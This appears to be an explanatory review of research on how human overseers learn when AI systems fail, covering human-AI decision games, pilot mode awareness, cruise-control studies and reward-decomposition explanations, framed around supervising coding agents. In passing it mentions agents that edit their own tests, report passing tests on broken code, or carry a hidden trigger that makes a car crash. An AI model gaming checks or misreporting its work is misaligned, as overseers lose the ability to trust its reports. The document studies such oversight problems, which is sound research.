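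Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary using a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin advised players on whether each object was defective. Players could accept the advice or press a button to get the correct answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

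The researchers set the rule for defective objects at random, so players could not work out for themselves which objects were defective. This removed the influence of task skill, and players could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes, for instance on every small circle. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game.

Players learned the boundary gradually and often unevenly. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles. The player kept accepting its advice about small blue ones and lost money, then learned to override those too, but slipped up again on a small red one. The player treated all small circles as a problem only after about 45 rounds. Bansal and colleagues call a model like the player's early one over-fitted, because it misses some situations in which the system fails. A player with an over-generalized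 model might distrust every small shape, which would catch all of Marvin's errors on small circles but also lead the player to override good advice about small squares.

Players learned simple failure boundaries more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when objects had more visible features, since any of them might have predicted a failure.

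Players had more trouble with erratic boundaries. When Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong only 70 or 85 percent of the time inside it, players still improved, and by the end nearly all made the best choice. But when Marvin also made mistakes on 15 percent of the objects outside the boundary, the share who chose well stayed close to half. The payoffs may be part of the reason. In that version, accepting Marvin's advice outside the boundary earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so players had little to gain from learning to trust it.

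The results probably overstate how well overseers would do in practice. Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may have removed some who tried but could not learn the boundary. Players also found out after every round what their choice had earned. An overseer who accepts a silent failure gets no such feedback and may go on trusting the agent in the situations where it fails. An overseer who never checks the test files also won't learn from experience that there are failures in them.

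### Telling operators how AI agents fail

Operators might avoid this slow learning if someone described the agents' errors to them in advance. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) tested this with 80 people who had to place food and a generator in a city struck by a storm. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator. Each agent also drew a map that combined information about flooding and no-go areas. Participants could accept an agent's suggestion or choose another place.

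The study had four groups of 20. For half the participants, the agents processed information differently and drew conflicting maps, one correct and one wrong. For the other half, the agents drew identical maps, which were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. Within each half, the researchers explained to one group, but not the other, how the agents could be inconsistent and how this affected the maps.

Participants who had the explanation looked at less information, decided faster and agreed with the agents more often. When the maps were identical, their decisions were about as good as those of the uninformed group. This is unsurprising, because understanding the agents could not give anyone a correct map when both were wrong. When the maps conflicted, the uninformed participants made better decisions on average. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made them more vigilant, while the explanation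 gave the others an "illusion of understanding". The informed participants may have noticed the conflict but treated it as normal because they already had an explanation for it.

Narayanan and Feigh are more optimistic about the explanation than these averages suggest, because the informed group improved over the 12 tasks when the maps conflicted. Its scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by about 1.0 point per task, while the uninformed group's rose by about 0.6, a rise that was not statistically significant. But the two rates are too uncertain to show that the informed group improved faster. The explanation also did not make participants better at agreeing with the agents when the agents were right and disagreeing when they were wrong. It may have been the wrong kind of knowledge, because it covered why the agents conflicted but not which one to believe in a particular case.

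Anthis and colleagues studied what people learn from the pattern of an AI tool's errors when they get no explanation. They showed 577 Americans ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

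More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more because they would be surprising. They now suggest that it also matters how clearly people can see the pattern of failures, not only whether the failures match their expectations. Both patterns in the experiment were fairly easy to spot. However, the bids measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people could have picked out the diagrams it was about to get wrong.

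There is still little evidence on how the pattern of errors affects detection. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that few earlier studies had compared error patterns. Narayanan and Feigh's agents and Anthis and colleagues' tool also did short, well-defined tasks, which are much easier to check than an hour of coding by an agent.

### Generalizing from one answer to others

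Overseers rarely see enough of an agent's work to learn its whole error boundary, so they have to generalize from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after they have seen its answer to another question, x′. The effect of seeing that answer is

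Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f),

where b(x | f) is what the person believed beforehand.

To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to select most of the later questions.

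BERT predicted these changes fairly well. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People responded more to mistakes than to successes. On random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Seeing a model fail at an easy question lowered people's expectations for hard ones, while seeing it succeed at an easy question often left their expectations unchanged.

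These habits can make a more capable model riskier to use. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but someone who sees it solve a few problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. They may then get more errors than if they had used the weaker model only for arithmetic.

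The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Each comparison earned a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the person's belief that it would, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. When α was 1, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When α was 99, which represents someone who will use a model only if they are at least 99 percent sure of it, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379. The much weaker Alpaca model scored 0.392.

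The models differ little at this setting, but all the scores are worryingly low. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. These beliefs are BERT's predictions rather than those of people who had worked with the models, and all eight models are now well behind the best. Vafa and colleagues also expected people to generalize differently as they became more familiar with language models.

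To explain why people generalize as they do, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Their study used 414 school math problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got each one right. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans found harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem and gained more after it solved a hard one.

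Experience did not always correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI system, and saw after each choice whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans did better on the easy problems (78 percent against 66) and the AI system did better on the hard ones (66 percent against 23). At the end, 34 percent chose the AI system for both types. When the researchers removed its name and other humanlike features and presented it as a "black box", only 15 percent did so, and the share who chose the human for easy problems and the AI system for hard ones rose from 55 to 73 percent. Each group had fewer than 60 people. If overseers of coding agents reason the same way, they may see an agent fix a difficult bug and then skip reviewing its easy changes, some of which could be wrong.

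The kind of mistake also affects how people judge a system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot, some of them reasonable misunderstandings and others bizarre. The bizarre answers lowered estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did, although other parents had rated both kinds equally unhelpful. An overseer with the same tendency would react more strongly to an absurd error than to a plausible one that does just as much harm.

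*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) also found that people expect AI to resemble humans. Their predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Both assumptions would lead an overseer to check too little after an impressive success.

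Anthis and colleagues' result only partly fits this work. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them, but did not reliably make them less willing to pay for the tool. People may therefore reach the conclusion Dreyfuss and Raux describe but not always act on it.

Researchers disagree about how to make AI failures easier to anticipate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the underlying problem as uneven reliability, where a model answers one question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests building AI systems that reproduce more of the mental processes behind human performance, so their failures are easier to detect and interpret. Anthis and colleagues point out that a tool can be predictable without resembling a person, since people aren't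 surprised that a calculator can multiply large numbers but can't hold a conversation. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose systems with simple, consistent error boundaries, even if they are slightly less accurate.

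## Evidence from aircraft, industrial plants and driver assistance

For decades before anyone supervised a coding agent, researchers studied people who supervised automation in cockpits, factories and cars. The belief that accurate mental models help people catch failures comes mainly from that work. But the researchers more often tested what people knew, or how they responded to a failure they could easily see, than whether they noticed a failure.

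### Learning how a control panel works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a machine works inside helps people learn to operate it. Forty people learned ten procedures for operating a panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights, with the goal of making one of the lights flash. Half the participants first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship in *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram in which power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, which stored it, and from either accumulator to the phasers. The other half learned the same procedures by rote.

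Two of the procedures were for normal operation and eight were for malfunctions, where the diagram could save effort. For example, if the booster's light stayed off after the power came on, someone who knew the diagram could tell that no energy could reach the phasers and report the failure without pressing any buttons.

| | Knew how the device worked | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
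| Correct responses over three memory tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The lesson on how the device worked took 1,141 seconds on average but saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. It also made what an overseer would call false alarms more common. In about 49 trials, people who had taken the lesson gave up without pressing the first firing button even though the phasers could still have fired, compared with about 15 trials for the rote group.

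Both groups did badly when the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire. The fault then had to be in the phasers, so switching to the other accumulator could not help, yet most people tried it. After a week, only 11 percent of responses from people who knew the diagram were correct, compared with 21 percent from the rote group. It was possible to work out the fault from the diagram, but people followed a habit they had picked up from the other malfunctions.

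In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the diagram needed an average of 9.2 actions to deal with each malfunction the first time they met it, and the others needed 23.1. With practice, the two groups became about equally efficient. All five people without the diagram said at some point that the device was unreliable or unpredictable, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. Without a model, they had trouble telling whether a fault had a definite cause or happened by chance.

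Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only when people need to infer what to do and can use the knowledge to infer it. Telephone users don't need to understand the exchange, because dialling is simple and they already know how to do it. In a later report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras added that a device's overall function and the general principles behind it are not important for inferring what to do. By the same reasoning, a lecture on neural networks should do little to help the overseer of the invoice agent. Learning how the agent earned its reward should help more, because the overseer can infer a specific check from it.

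The experiment is weaker evidence about noticing failures, because participants knew that malfunctions would occur and could see at once that something was wrong when the light did not flash.

### Pilots and mode awareness

Airline pilots supervise far more complicated devices. A flight management system can steer an aircraft, control its speed and follow a programmed route. It has many modes, or settings that determine what the automation controls and which targets it follows. The system can change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Pilots in an earlier study by Sarter and Woods reported that such changes surprised them.

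Mode awareness is a supervisor's ability to keep track of what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes how a lack of it contributed to an airliner crashing short of the runway at Bangalore. The pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT without realising it. In that mode, the engines idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route.

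Sarter and Woods tested what pilots understood by having 20 of them fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown such aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. During the flight, which took about an hour, the researchers introduced unusual events and asked questions in quiet periods, so that pilots had to apply their knowledge to the flight they were on.

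Most pilots handled the routine tasks well, but more than 14 of the 20 had difficulty with each of seven less common ones. For example, just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttles forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so they will advance again if a pilot only pulls them back. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the throttles, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle.

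Three of the 16 realised their omission when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, knowledge that people can recite but don't use when they need it. These pilots would have answered correctly on a quiz that mentioned the autothrottle. An overseer might likewise say, when asked, that an agent can edit its tests, but not think of this while reviewing its work.

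The researchers also cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main sign of the failure was that some symbols disappeared from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. Once they noticed, about half could explain the consequences. This failure was closer to a silent one than anything in the control-panel experiment. However, the researchers did not time the pilots precisely or test whether those who understood the system better noticed sooner. Sarter and Woods partly blame the display, because people easily overlook something that has disappeared.

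Experience helped less than one might expect, as the 14 experienced pilots and six trainees differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Five of the trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its targets, compared with two of the experienced pilots. One pilot told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get through most flights with a few familiar modes, so they seldom meet the situations that would expose gaps in their knowledge.

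The study shows that trained professionals can use a system for years without understanding how it behaves in rare situations. It is less informative about whether better understanding would have prevented their mistakes. Poor displays could cause both the gaps in understanding and the mistakes, because a pilot who can't see what the automation is doing has trouble learning how it works and noticing when it fails.

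### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automated system called MCAS that could push its nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air, and on this aircraft that sensor was faulty. Indonesian investigators wrote in their final report, quoted by The Phnom Penh Post, that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS".

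The pilots therefore had no chance to form an accurate mental model of the system that was counteracting their inputs. They could feel the aircraft's movements and see many warnings, but they had not learned to consider MCAS as a possible cause.

Boeing had not expected pilots to need this knowledge. According to the magazine Flying, the company assumed they would easily recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a fault in which the aircraft's tail surfaces move without a command. Pilots had already learned a procedure for runaway trim. The assumption resembles Kieras and Bovair's telephone example, because people who recognise a situation and know what to do don't have to work out its cause.

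After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as the safety assessments assumed. The report, as quoted in Aerospace America, explains that several simultaneous alerts can increase pilots' workload, and that the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing's designers had relied on an incorrect mental model of the pilots. The NTSB recommended better ways to test assumptions about how pilots will respond.

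These accidents are strong evidence that leaving a system out of pilot training can be dangerous, but they can't show how much the training would have helped. Karmini and Mason (2019) reported in *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* that investigators blamed the crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. The aircraft's previous flight had also had control problems, yet its crew landed safely. Boeing later changed both the training and the design, so a safer record since then would not show which change was responsible. MCAS now works only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and always lets pilots override it with the control column.

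### What drivers learn about cruise control

Experiments on adaptive cruise control can separate these influences better. This system keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors miss some objects, so drivers must be ready to take over. In a 2013 experiment, Beggiato and Krems examined how the first description drivers receive affects what they later believe. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* (Beggiato, 2014) reports this experiment and a study on real roads.

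In the simulator experiment, 51 drivers formed three matched groups, which each read a different description of the same system. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway three times within six weeks. By the end, the other two groups' mental models had moved towards that of the correctly informed group.

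The drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive. Beggiato used how fast they completed it to measure attention, since drivers who expected trouble should leave the task and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task when they approached a situation the system might not handle. Drivers whose description had left out these problems did so only after experiencing them once. The correct description therefore improved attention at the first encounter, which matters most if the first failure could cause a crash.

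With experience, drivers who had read about problems that never occurred also began to forget them, and by the second drive they were paying less attention in the situations the warnings described. Forgetting was useful here because the warnings were false, but drivers cannot tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare failure until the failure happens. In the road study, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times, they also tended to forget the real limitations that they did not encounter.

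Telling drivers about the system's limits in advance did not put them off using it. Their trust rose steadily even though they met those limits, while trust fell steadily among drivers whose description had left the limits out. For oversight, the attention measure is more useful than trust because it shows what drivers did when the system might fail.

### How drivers respond at the system's limits

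Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, scored drivers' mental models and then measured how the drivers dealt with failures. They screened 231 people with four questions about adaptive cruise control. People who got at most one right could join a "weak" group, and those who got at least three right could join a "strong" group. To widen the difference, the researchers taught the strong group about the system's limits in detail and gave the weak group only basic instructions. In a later test, the strong group averaged 93 percent and the weak group 66 percent, with 39 drivers in each. On questions about the system's limits, the averages were 92 and 47 percent.

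In the simulator, a car in front sometimes moved aside to reveal a hazard. The cruise control did not react to three of these hazards: a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car that had drifted towards the edge of the lane. In another event, it detected a slow car and braked.

| Measure | Cruise control did not react (three events) | Cruise control braked (one event) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch it off | Shorter in the strong group (p = 0.07) | No reliable difference (p = 0.57) |
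| Closest distance to the hazard | Greater in the strong group (p = 0.04) | Not reported |
| Correlation between test score and time to switch it off | −0.31 to −0.36 | No reliable correlation (p = 0.91) |

The negative correlations mean that drivers with higher scores tended to switch the system off sooner when it did not react. The squared correlations indicate that the scores accounted for about 10 to 13 percent of the variation in response time. Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and one in the strong group hit the drifting car. There were too few crashes to show a difference between the groups.

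This study provides some of the most direct evidence that people with accurate mental models respond better to failure, but it has several limitations. The researchers did not assign drivers to groups at random. Eighteen drivers in the strong group had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group, so some of the difference may come from practice. The researchers also excluded the 91 people with middling scores on the screening questions, which tends to make a correlation larger than it would be among ordinary drivers. The response times cover only people who switched the system off, not those who changed lanes with it still running.

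The strong group may also have been more suspicious in general. When the cruise control did brake for the slow car, nine drivers in the strong group left it on, compared with 16 in the weak group. Switching it off was not clearly wrong, because the system had slowed the car well below the speed of the surrounding traffic. But a false-alarm rate can't be calculated, because the researchers reported too few events in which drivers could safely do nothing. The study therefore can't separate how well drivers recognized failures from how readily they intervened.

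Other studies support this. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 people. Among those who already used the system, mental models influenced reactions when it failed, but trust in it did not. *Advanced vehicle technology*, which also had 78 drivers, found that those with stronger mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in normal driving. This may be a further analysis of Gaspar and colleagues' drivers rather than independent evidence. Gaspar and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Dickie and Boyle, in which drivers who didn't know the system's limits, or were unsure of them, used it more often on curvy roads. Knowledge of a system's limits may therefore prevent some failures by changing where people use it, as well as helping them respond when it fails.

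The strong group's lesson met Kieras and Bovair's condition because it told drivers when they would have to act. It explained how the radar works but also described particular limits, so the results don't show whether the explanation helped more than a list of situations to watch for would have on its own.

### Causes that knowledge may not cure

People also miss failures for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. Her main examples came from industrial plants such as chemical works. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators must then step in when something unusual happens, after months with little practice at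 controlling the plant.

Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need to know what state the plant is in, as well as how it works. People who controlled a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch an automated process lose track of it and respond slowly or wrongly when they have to take over. Kessel and Wickens (1982) found that people who had first controlled a simulated system by hand were later better at detecting its failures than people who had only monitored it. Practice may also have given them a better mental model, so it is hard to completely separate the out-of-the-loop problem from poor understanding.

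Automation complacency is another cause of missed failures. *By the Book* (Bhana, 2010) defines it broadly as an operator no longer supervising and monitoring the automation appropriately. Bhana surveyed airline pilots about habits such as deliberately checking the automation's mode after reprogramming a route. He recommends good written guidance and procedures, which can make people check even when they expect to find nothing. Bainbridge was pessimistic about relying on vigilance alone, citing research that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens.

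Complacency can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable decision to spend time elsewhere. If an automated system has worked 1,000 times, an operator has good reason to check it less than one that fails every day. But the operator may have seen no failures either because none occurred or because nobody was checking. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, studies of pilots have found that automation can give them more time to think ahead but can also make them less aware of what is happening.

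Knowing which moments need attention can reduce complacency. In Beggiato's study, correctly informed drivers kept working on their visual task for most of the journey and looked up when the system might fail. Asking drivers to do this is more realistic than asking them to watch constantly, but it doesn't help them catch failures that nobody has warned them about.

A missed failure can have several possible explanations. Gaspar and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Victor and others in which some drivers of a highly automated car looked at an object in the road for several seconds and still hit it. Looking away alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. A weak mental model may have led the drivers to wrongly expect the car to avoid the object, or they may have been too far out of the loop to act in time. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to record where people looked, what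 they expected and when they began to respond.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Overseers of AI agents share several of these problems. They supervise something that usually works, so they get little practice with its failures. They may know a fact about the agent without using it, as the pilots did with the autothrottle. Employers may also leave a capability out of overseers' training, assuming they will recognise any trouble it causes. Bainbridge also noted that if a company automates decisions because a computer can make them faster and take more into account, a person cannot check each one as it happens. This difficulty has grown with AI.

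These systems differ from agents most in what people can learn about them. Engineers wrote the rule that makes the autothrottle advance below 64 knots, so an instructor can state it exactly and a pilot can rely on it. An agent's behaviour comes from training, so an instructor can accurately teach overseers its reward and permissions, but any account of what it will do is partly a forecast. The benefits that Kieras and Bovair measured came from a complete and correct diagram, which overseers of agents seldom have.

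Aircraft systems also change slowly compared with agents. In Beggiato's road study, drivers' learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after about 185 kilometres, or three and a half hours of driving. An overseer could become similarly familiar with an agent and then lose the benefit when its developer releases a new version. Drivers' folk theories about phantom braking suggest that cars with frequent software updates already have this problem. Training that exposes people to failures would also have to keep up with the updates.

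Finally, drivers and pilots can often check the automation against the road or the horizon. A driver can see a motorcycle getting closer without understanding radar, for example. An agent's overseer mostly sees text, some of it written by the agent itself, and a report that all tests pass reads the same whether or not the program works. The lost glideslope signal is a closer parallel to this than the motorcycle, because pilots had to notice that something was missing. If obvious physical cues helped drivers catch failures in the experiments, an agent's overseer with an equally good mental model may still miss more.

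The lack of cues could also make knowledge more valuable, since an overseer who knows what to test can produce evidence that would not otherwise appear. Overseers of coding agents often have time to do this because they can test a finished program further before accepting it, whereas a pilot has to deal with a failure while flying the aircraft.

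## Experiments that reveal an agent's reward or training to the overseer

Testing what people gain from knowing about an agent's reward or training requires experiments with trained agents, because the systems in experiments with pilots and drivers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers have shown people which rewards an agent expects, what surroundings it learned in or what data it learned from, and then measured how well they understood the agent or found its faults. Some of these methods improved people's understanding but not their decisions. Others helped people find one fault but taught them little else about the agent.

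### Splitting a reward into parts

An agent trained by Q-learning or a similar method has a single estimate of future reward for each action. Someone who saw these estimates would know which action the agent preferred, but not why. Reward decomposition supplies the reasons. Designers sort the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type. The total reward is the sum of the types, so the estimates add up too:

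Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the part of the estimate that comes from rewards of type c. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent in a war game can attack either a weak enemy fort or a strong one, and has these estimates:

| Reward type | Attack the weak fort | Attack the strong fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemies | +20 | +50 |
| Destroying enemies | +100 | +30 |
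| Harming allies | −40 | −10 |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

The agent attacks the weak fort because its predicted total for doing so is 80 points, compared with 70 for the alternative. An overseer who sees the parts of each total can tell that the preference comes from the points for destroying an enemy. They can also see that the agent predicts a loss of 40 points for harming allies, although the fort belongs to an enemy. An overseer who saw only the totals would not see that loss, and so would have no reason to question it.

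### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this method on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied AI. They built a simple war game in which an agent had to attack one of four objects on each map. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage, and its remaining health carried over to the next map.

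For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of four groups. The control group saw only the agent's actions and the score. Another group also saw reward bars, which displayed the agent's estimates for six types of reward. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected those estimates. To make the maps, the researchers changed one thing in the game at a time, such as by turning an ally into an enemy, and measured how much each estimate changed. The fourth group saw both bars and maps.

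At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric. Each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent aimed to maximise its score, was worth 25 percent. Participants earned a little extra for finer points, such as recognising that the agent took its future score into account, and lost a little for errors, such as thinking it tried to preserve its own health. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on more than 80 percent of the codes. One of them then coded the remaining answers.

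Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues combined everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, that group scored significantly higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The reward bars therefore seem to have helped, but the combined group includes people who also saw the maps, so we can't conclude from this result that the bars are enough on their own.

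The two displays also drew attention to different things:

| What participants noticed | Number who mentioned it | Display most of them had seen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | Reward bars (36 of 46) |
| It takes future rewards into account | 13 | Reward bars (9 of 13) |
| It expects penalties for harming allies when it should not | 8 | Reward bars (8 of 8) |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | Saliency maps (10 of 15) |

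The eight people who noticed the unwarranted penalties had found a real fault. The agent's estimates for harming allies were often very low even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia. Nobody could have found the fault by watching the agent play, because the agent appeared never to attack an ally when it had another choice.

The fault came from the agent's training. The researchers had used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available:

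δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is the next action, which may be random. The agent chose actions at random 90 percent of the time early in training and still did so 10 percent of the time by the end. Some of these random actions hit allies, so the agent's estimates included penalties for future accidents.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every map has one ally among its four objects, hitting an ally costs 100 points, and 10 percent of attacks are random. The agent then hits an ally on 2.5 percent of its moves. If γ is 0.9, as in the experiment, and the game never ends, this lowers the estimate for every action by 0.025 × 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 22.5 points. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the estimates still included the reduction they had caused.

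About half of the 124 participants saw reward bars, which made this fault visible, but only eight of them reported it. The researchers had not asked anyone to look for faults, and a direct question might have produced more reports. They also did not tell participants about SARSA, the training method that caused the fault, so the experiment can't show whether explaining it would have helped more people notice the problem.

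Better descriptions of the agent did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On some decisions where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group beat the 25 percent expected from guessing. On three others, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both displays tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong.

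The group with both displays also spent more time studying them. Compared with the control group, it took more extra time than the bars-only and maps-only groups combined. Its members still ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Longer study may therefore explain some of their advantage in describing the agent. The extra time is also a drawback for an overseer with many actions to review.

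### Finding a fault that people know is there

In other experiments, participants had to say what was wrong with a faulty agent. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, one of which could not see its own ship. Sixty people watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations and answered again.

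Each explanation was a counterfactual state, a game image meant to show the smallest change that would make the agent act differently. If an agent moves left to avoid an alien, for example, the counterfactual image might show the same scene without the alien. Half the participants saw images generated by a neural network. For the other half, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar ones in which the agent had acted differently.

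In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) studied a fault that appears only in certain conditions. They combined two driving agents so that a simulated car drove normally until it reached a particular lane and position relative to another car, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger. Eight could request video clips by describing a situation, such as "starts in lane 2, above another car", and the other five watched clips that a program had selected as important. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) published each person's scores in a longer account of what appears to be the same experiment, also titled *ASQ-IT*.

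In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) had 60 people study ten crashes of a simulated car with explanations, then diagnose new crashes without them. Half the participants learned which earlier action had led to each crash and what the car could have done instead, while the others learned only which action had led to it.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people investigated why robots had failed to make coffee in a game world. The researchers had trained each robot in an unchanging environment, then moved, removed or blocked an object. All participants saw a video and four still images of the failure, and 37 of them also saw images of what the robot had expected to see, generated by a model that had learned from the same training experience. These additional images showed people something about the robot's training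 environment.

The results differed sharply:

| Study | What participants had to do | With the method under test | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Pick the flawed agent | 90% correct, up from 57% after the videos alone | 47% correct, down from 63% |
| Amitai and colleagues | Name the trigger (0 to 3 points) | 1.88 points, up from 1.0 before checking | 1.4 points, down from 2.0 |
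| Gajcin and Dusparic | Name the action that led to the crash | 42.6% correct | 42.2% correct |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Say how the car could have avoided it | 17.0% correct | 18.5% correct |
| Singh and colleagues | Name the change that caused the failure | 64.9% correct | 26.5% correct |

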